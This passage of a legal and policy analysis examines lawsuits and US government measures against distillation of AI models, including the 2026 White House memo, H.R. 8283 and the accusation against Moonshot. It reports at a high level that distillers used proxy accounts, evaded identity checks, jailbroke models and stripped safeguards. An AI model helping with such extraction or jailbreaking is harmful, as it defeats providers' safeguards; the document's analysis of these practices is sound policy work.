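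A court could also refuse to enforce the clause because it restricts competition. California generally voids contracts that keep people from engaging in a lawful business, although its Supreme Court held in 2020 that the validity of a restraint between businesses depends on its effect on competition. A ban on training any competing model is harder to justify under that test if the provider dominates its market.

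### Claims that do not depend on the promise

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, lets victims sue people who access a computer without authorization. In Van Buren v. United States (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer had not violated the act by searching a license-plate database for an improper purpose, because he was allowed to use the database. Henderson and Lemley infer that a customer with valid access doesn't violate the act by breaking the terms of service.

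This seems right for an ordinary customer, but less so for someone the provider has banned. In Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), the Ninth Circuit found a violation where a company kept accessing Facebook after Facebook had told it by letter to stop. A lab that kept opening accounts under false names after a provider had banned it would be in a similar position. Henderson and Lemley themselves expect claims to be stronger when someone bypasses a login.

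The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. It is a poor fit for distillation, because outputs probably aren't copyrighted and the provider supplies them voluntarily. Trespass law is also a poor fit in California, where the owner of a computer must show harm to the computer itself.

Trade-secret law seems more promising at first. In Compulife v. Newman (2020), a company let the public look up life insurance quotes one at a time, and a competitor used a bot to collect millions of them. The Eleventh Circuit held that taking so many could amount to stealing the secret database behind them, even though each quote was public. In 2024 it upheld a finding of misappropriation.

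Distillers collect outputs in bulk too, but a model does not store its answers in a database, and a student model trained on those answers has different weights from the teacher. The provider also sells the answers and lets customers publish them, so it is hard to call them secret. It would be easier to call hidden reasoning traces secret. Henderson and Lemley add that both state and federal law permit reverse engineering, so the outcome would depend largely on whether the distiller obtained access honestly.

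The alleged false accounts could also support a fraud claim. The provider would have to show that it relied on a lie about who or where the customer was, and that it lost something as a result. Copyright law is less likely to preempt this claim, because infringement doesn't require a lie. The loss could be hard to prove if the customer paid full price, but easy if the customer lied to get free credits.

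### What the provider could recover

Contract damages are meant to put the provider where it would have been if the customer had kept the promise. The provider's loss would be the business that went to the student model, not the fees for the outputs, which the customer has normally paid. The provider would have to separate sales lost to distillation from sales the rival would have won with its own engineering.

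A lawsuit would at least produce better evidence, because a US court can order a company to hand over its training records. The court could also order the company to stop using the student model, though this would achieve little if anyone had already downloaded the weights.

Providers could strengthen their legal position by charging a separate, higher price for outputs used in training. Courts are less likely to find a promise to pay preempted, and the unpaid price would provide a figure for damages. But a provider that wants to keep competitors out may not want to sell them training data at any price.

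### Three possible defendants

If a US company accepted the API terms, bought a million outputs and used them to train a chatbot that it sold to the provider's customers, it would plainly have broken its contract with the provider. Whether copyright law preempts the claim depends on the court. The provider would probably win under ProCD but could well lose in the Second Circuit. If it won, it could prove damages more easily by pointing to particular customers who had switched, and it could collect from the company's US bank accounts.

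But the dispute might never reach court. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) found arbitration clauses in the terms of 51% of the 86 AI tools it studied, though many of these clauses exempt intellectual property disputes. A private arbitrator's decision would not bind courts in later cases.

If a foreign lab buys its access through a proxy reseller, the reseller has accepted the provider's terms, but the lab may have agreed only to the reseller's. The provider would have to show that the reseller acted on the lab's behalf, or sue the lab for inducing the reseller to break its contract. Thomson Reuters brought a similar interference claim against Ross, alongside its copyright claim. On appeal, Ross did not dispute that it was responsible for what LegalEase did, so the Third Circuit did not need to decide when a company is responsible for its supplier's actions.

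Courts have often held that copyright law preempts interference claims. Fraud and anti-hacking claims would be stronger if the lab knew that the reseller was using false accounts. The anti-hacking law could allow the provider to recover what it spent investigating the intrusion, but that might be a tiny fraction of the student model's value.

A provider might collect little from DeepSeek even if it won a large judgment. A US court would first need jurisdiction over DeepSeek, which could ignore the case and lose by default without handing over any records. The United States and China have no treaty on enforcing each other's civil judgments. Chinese courts have recognized some American ones, but a provider could hardly count on that in a dispute the Chinese government calls groundless. If Chinese courts refused, collection would depend on DeepSeek's assets in the United States or another cooperative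 country. Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York, is a more realistic target.

The developer who downloads outputs that other people posted is the safest of the three. A developer who trains on Alpaca's examples without an OpenAI account has promised OpenAI nothing, so OpenAI has no contract claim. A developer with an account could argue that the clause covers only outputs that OpenAI returned to that account. Copyright law would probably preempt a claim that the developer had unjustly profited from the text. The provider might sue the person who posted the outputs, but its terms generally allow customers to share them. The developer would be at risk only after arranging for someone else to collect the data, because a court could treat the two as acting together.

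### The charge of hypocrisy

Henderson and Lemley think courts are right to be reluctant. They argue that the competing-models clause concentrates power in a few companies, discourages legitimate research and creates something close to a copyright that Congress never granted. They would rather legislatures decide which uses of AI to forbid, and members of Congress have since proposed new remedies against distillation. Henderson and Lemley also see "a certain hypocrisy" in companies that call training on the public's data fair use and then forbid others to train on theirs.

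The companies can reasonably reply that fair use is an exception to copyright and does not release anyone from a promise. A person who reads an open web page has usually promised its author nothing, but an API customer has accepted the provider's conditions in exchange for access. Someone can therefore consistently believe that public text is free to learn from and that customers should keep their agreements.

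This reply works against the US company in the example above and, to a lesser extent, against the foreign lab. It does not work against the developer who downloaded posted outputs, because AI companies defend the same practice when they train on the open web. The reply is also weaker if the AI company ignored the terms of the websites it collected from. Henderson and Lemley cite the allegation that OpenAI trained on YouTube videos in violation of YouTube's terms. A distiller who buys API access has also at least paid for the text, while AI companies have not paid most of the authors whose work was used to train the teacher model.

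The inconsistency also gives providers a practical reason not to sue. If OpenAI persuaded a court that terms of service can forbid training on text OpenAI doesn't own, website owners could cite the ruling against OpenAI. If it lost, distillers would know the clause was weak.

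## US proposals to restrict distillation and the objections

A provider that sues over distillation has to identify who is behind the accounts, prove that the outputs were used to train a rival model, bring a company that may be foreign before a court, and win an effective remedy. The US government can impose export controls and sanctions without winning a lawsuit, but it needs a national security or foreign policy reason. In April 2026 the White House began treating distillation as such a reason.

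### The White House memorandum

On April 23, 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent memorandum NSTM-4 to the heads of federal departments and agencies. Asia Times quotes him as writing that foreign entities, mainly in China, were using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to distil American models. They also allegedly used jailbreaking, which means wording requests so that a model ignores its restrictions. The memo named no companies, as Defense One (2026) pointed out.

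Kratsios argued that the copies fall short of the originals but sell for less, and that distillers can strip out the safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that favors tougher measures, adds that distillation lets China get around US controls on AI chips, because its labs can distill American models instead of training their own. That overstates the case, because a distiller still needs chips to pretrain the student model and to run it for customers.

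Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that NSTM-4 committed the administration to telling AI companies about distillers and their tactics, helping the companies coordinate, and developing best practices with them. The administration also promised to "explore a range of measures" against the foreign actors, but NSTM-4 itself did not penalize anyone. The next day, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message.

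### The accusation over Kimi K3

In a July 22 post on X, Kratsios claimed that Moonshot had distilled Fable, Anthropic's newest model, to develop Kimi K3. He said Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models that could switch quickly between methods of access to avoid detection. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Kratsios did not explain how the government knew this, and that Moonshot did not answer a request for comment before publication.

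Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied on X that K3 had come out only two weeks after Fable, which became public on July 1. Xian joked that Moonshot must have trained K3 "in JUST 15 DAYS" (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

This is a good reply to the claim about Fable. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot could hardly have pretrained a model of that size in two weeks. Fine-tuning is much faster, so Moonshot might have used some of Fable's outputs at the end of training, but they are unlikely to explain most of K3's ability. Xian did not address the broader charge that Moonshot had distilled other American models, which it would have had much more time to do.

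Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, called the alleged distillation "a heist of invaluable American Intellectual Property". According to Shen, several AI experts objected that nobody holds copyright in a model's outputs. They are probably right, but that doesn't settle whether Moonshot got its access by deception.

### What H.R. 8283 would do

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, had introduced a bill on distillation, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a week before NSTM-4. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, cosponsored it. The version cited here is the bill as introduced. The House Foreign Affairs Committee later amended it, so some details may have changed.

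The bill defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorized extraction of a closed-source model's capabilities to replicate, develop, train or improve another AI model. The person doing it must also do at least one of the following:

- get around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions
- use fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorized credentials
- break terms that specifically prohibit using the model's outputs or interactions to replicate, develop, train or improve another model

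A foreign company that signed up under its real name and paid in full could still count as an attacker, because breaking the provider's terms is enough to meet the definition. The new model doesn't have to compete with the old one, so the definition's reach depends on what each provider forbids. Google's general terms ban using outputs to train any machine learning model, so a foreign developer's use of outputs from a service under those terms to train a small sentiment classifier could be an attack. Doing the same with ChatGPT's outputs probably would not be, because OpenAI only forbids training competing models.

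The government could infer the purpose of the requests without the lab's training records, using the requests' volume, timing and coordination, their focus on particular capabilities, or how well they fit another model's development schedule. This would make an accusation easier to support but no more reliable, because testing a rival's model can produce much the same pattern.

The bill applies only to foreign persons and entities, and it covers foreign attackers from any country. If an American startup distilled Claude, the dispute would remain between the startup and Anthropic. The bill names China and Russia as countries of concern and lets the Secretary of State add others from an existing export-control list. It also covers foreign resellers who knowingly help entities of concern get around a provider's location restrictions, but exempts services that only help people in those countries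 reach the internet for free expression.

The Secretary of State would have to identify the attackers and resellers within 180 days of the bill becoming law. The State Department would then publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" of those who had conducted or directed attacks in the past year, and two kinds of penalty could follow.

One is the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties to which exports need a license. A committee of several agencies would have to vote within 210 days on whether to add the attackers, the resellers and their majority-owned affiliates. As introduced, the bill seems to require a vote only on those identified after the first assessment. If the State Department took all 180 days allowed for that assessment, the committee would have 30 days of new findings to vote on, and DeepSeek's alleged campaign in 2024 would not require a vote.

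The other penalty would let the President block all property that the attackers or resellers hold in the United States or through Americans, even for attacks that happened before the law existed. The bill exempts humanitarian transactions and US intelligence work, among other things. The criminal penalties would apply to violating the sanctions, not to distillation itself. An American cloud company could face them, for example, if it knowingly kept serving a blocked lab.

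Sanctions would avoid the problem of jurisdiction, because the government could impose them without DeepSeek appearing in a US court. They could also give the government a remedy where a provider has none, but their effect would depend on the company. Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York, has much more to lose than a lab with few American assets. The Entity List has had mixed results. The Commerce Department added Z.AI, then called Zhipu, to the list in January 2025, but the company has kept releasing competitive models.

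The President and the Commerce Department already have the power to do most of what H.R. 8283 proposes. The bill would mainly add an investigation, deadlines and a public list. Just Security approves of keeping sanctions optional, because the administration could offer to hold off if a lab stopped distilling. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost $35 million through 2031 and that its penalties would affect very few additional people and entities.

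The same estimate, dated May 28, describes the bill as "ordered reported" by the Foreign Affairs Committee on April 22, meaning the committee had approved it and sent it to the full House. Just Security thought Congress might add it to the annual defense bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) shows that the House had passed its version of the defense bill by mid-October, but that was not a separate vote on H.R. 8283. On November 15, Hansen (2026) was still urging the government in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* to pass the bill and put the accused labs on the Entity List. H.R. 8283 appears to have gone no further on its own by December.

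### Standards, shared information and identity checks

A second House bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, contains no penalties. The bill, from Pat Harrigan (R-North Carolina) and George Whitesides (D-California), would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing around open models. The bill would also set up a roundtable of governments and AI companies to develop standards for using AI in cyber defense, according to Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*.

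Harrigan argued that China can stay six to 12 months behind the United States for 5% to 10% of the cost, then overtake American companies when their market falters. Voluntary standards would do little to weaken that incentive. They might help smaller providers notice suspicious accounts, but the largest providers already look for them, and a lab that was caught would face no new penalty.

Companies could detect more distillation by sharing information, since a network of false accounts may use several providers at once. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, but Just Security reports that uncertainty about antitrust law limits what they exchange. The Law Reform Institute, where the article's author works, has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to confirm that narrow sharing about distillation is legal. The two agencies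 gave similar confirmation for cybersecurity in 2014, and Congress wrote a similar protection into law the next year. The author wants Congress to pass such a protection for AI security.

None of these measures would require an AI company to check who its customers are. H.R. 8283 treats evading an identity check as an attack, but lets each provider decide whether to have one. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, but it left office without adopting the rule. That rule covered rented computing power, so model APIs would need a similar one. An API rule would make false accounts more expensive, but a reseller could still pass the check with real documents and sell the access on. Honest customers would also have to hand over more information.

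| Measure | Backers | Obstacle it eases | What it leaves | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NSTM-4 | White House | Identity, through shared intelligence | Proof, jurisdiction and remedy | Issued April 2026 |
| H.R. 8283 | Huizenga, Moolenaar, FDD Action | Jurisdiction and remedy; partly proof | Much of the identity problem | Committee approved it in April; not law |
| Sanctions under existing law | Just Security, Hansen | Jurisdiction and remedy | Identity and proof | Available; Hansen was still calling for Entity List action in November |
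| AI Cyber Defense Act | Harrigan, Whitesides | Identity, if providers adopt the standards | Proof, jurisdiction and remedy | Announced October 2026; not law |
| Antitrust guidance | Law Reform Institute | Identity | Proof, jurisdiction and remedy | Requested in 2026 |
| Mandatory identity checks | Biden administration, for cloud companies | Identity | Resellers, proof, jurisdiction and remedy | Proposed in 2024; not adopted under Biden |

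### Objections to the measures

Some experts object that H.R. 8283 would base federal sanctions on private contracts, according to *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report that does not name the experts. They argue that the limits of the law would be unclear because terms of service differ between companies and can change often. They would limit the bill's definition to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction.

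Supporters can answer that a breach only makes a company eligible for sanctions and that officials would still decide whether to impose them, so the terms would not define a federal crime. The objection is still strong, because a provider could widen the definition by editing its own terms, and sanctions could follow from breaking a promise that a US court might refuse to enforce. Supporters would also lose very little by accepting the proposed fix. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax all used fraudulent accounts, so the narrower definition would still cover them.

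The same experts worry that the government would list companies on the word of their American competitors, and they want a public summary of the evidence for each accusation. The bill as introduced sets no standard of evidence and gives a listed company no procedure for challenging its listing. It also bars the State Department from publishing a provider's confidential information without permission, so an accuser could keep its evidence from the public.

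Just Security replies that sanctions already rest on undisclosed and often classified records. It argues that an unclassified report to Congress would improve a debate that has relied on the targeted companies' disclosures. That would be true if the report contained real evidence, but the government's record so far is not encouraging. Kratsios gave no evidence for the claim about Fable, and the joint advisory of September 2026 got some dates wrong.

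The definition could also cover researchers. If a university in Toronto had made Alpaca, its researchers could have met the bill's definition by breaking OpenAI's terms, even though they published everything and sold nothing. Safety researchers often send many coordinated requests about one dangerous capability, a pattern the bill treats as a sign of extraction. They would not meet the definition if they only tested the model, but they might if they used its answers to train a safer one. The bill exempts training that the provider permits, which gives the provider some control over research that might embarrass it.

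The US government is unlikely to sanction a Canadian university, and Kratsios has said that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation. Still, researchers cannot rely on an official's restraint as they could on an exemption. Some experts want explicit protection for safety research and open-source development, which would be easy to add.

Open models are a harder problem because many American companies build products on Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. Just Security acknowledges that blocking a Chinese lab would raise difficult questions for these companies, and that cloud providers would have to screen customers for ties to listed labs. Chen and Li report that nearly 200 American startups have asked the government not to cut off access to Chinese open models. Since April, Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee,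 have been investigating American products that incorporate Chinese models. Sanctions cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, so they might burden the American users of a distilled model more than the lab that made it.

The measures could also entrench the leading AI companies. H.R. 8283 could take away the cheap models that American startups depend on, though it would not stop them from competing with OpenAI. Large companies can also afford to screen customers more easily than small companies can. Harrigan's concern that China saves money by copying American models is a stronger reason to penalize large-scale copying than to restrict everyone who uses the resulting models.

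### China's response

In July, China rejected the accusation against Moonshot and said its AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce said the same month that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. In September, the ministry responded to the joint advisory by calling distillation a neutral technique that developers use worldwide and accusing Washington of a double standard, Chen and Li report.

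Distillation is common, as the ministry says, but the American complaint is about distilling against a provider's rules, often through false accounts. DeepSeek, by contrast, permits American companies to distil R1.

The ministry also promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese AI companies. It did not specify them, but in April 2025 China responded to new American tariffs by restricting exports of several rare earth metals, which American manufacturers need for magnets and electronics.
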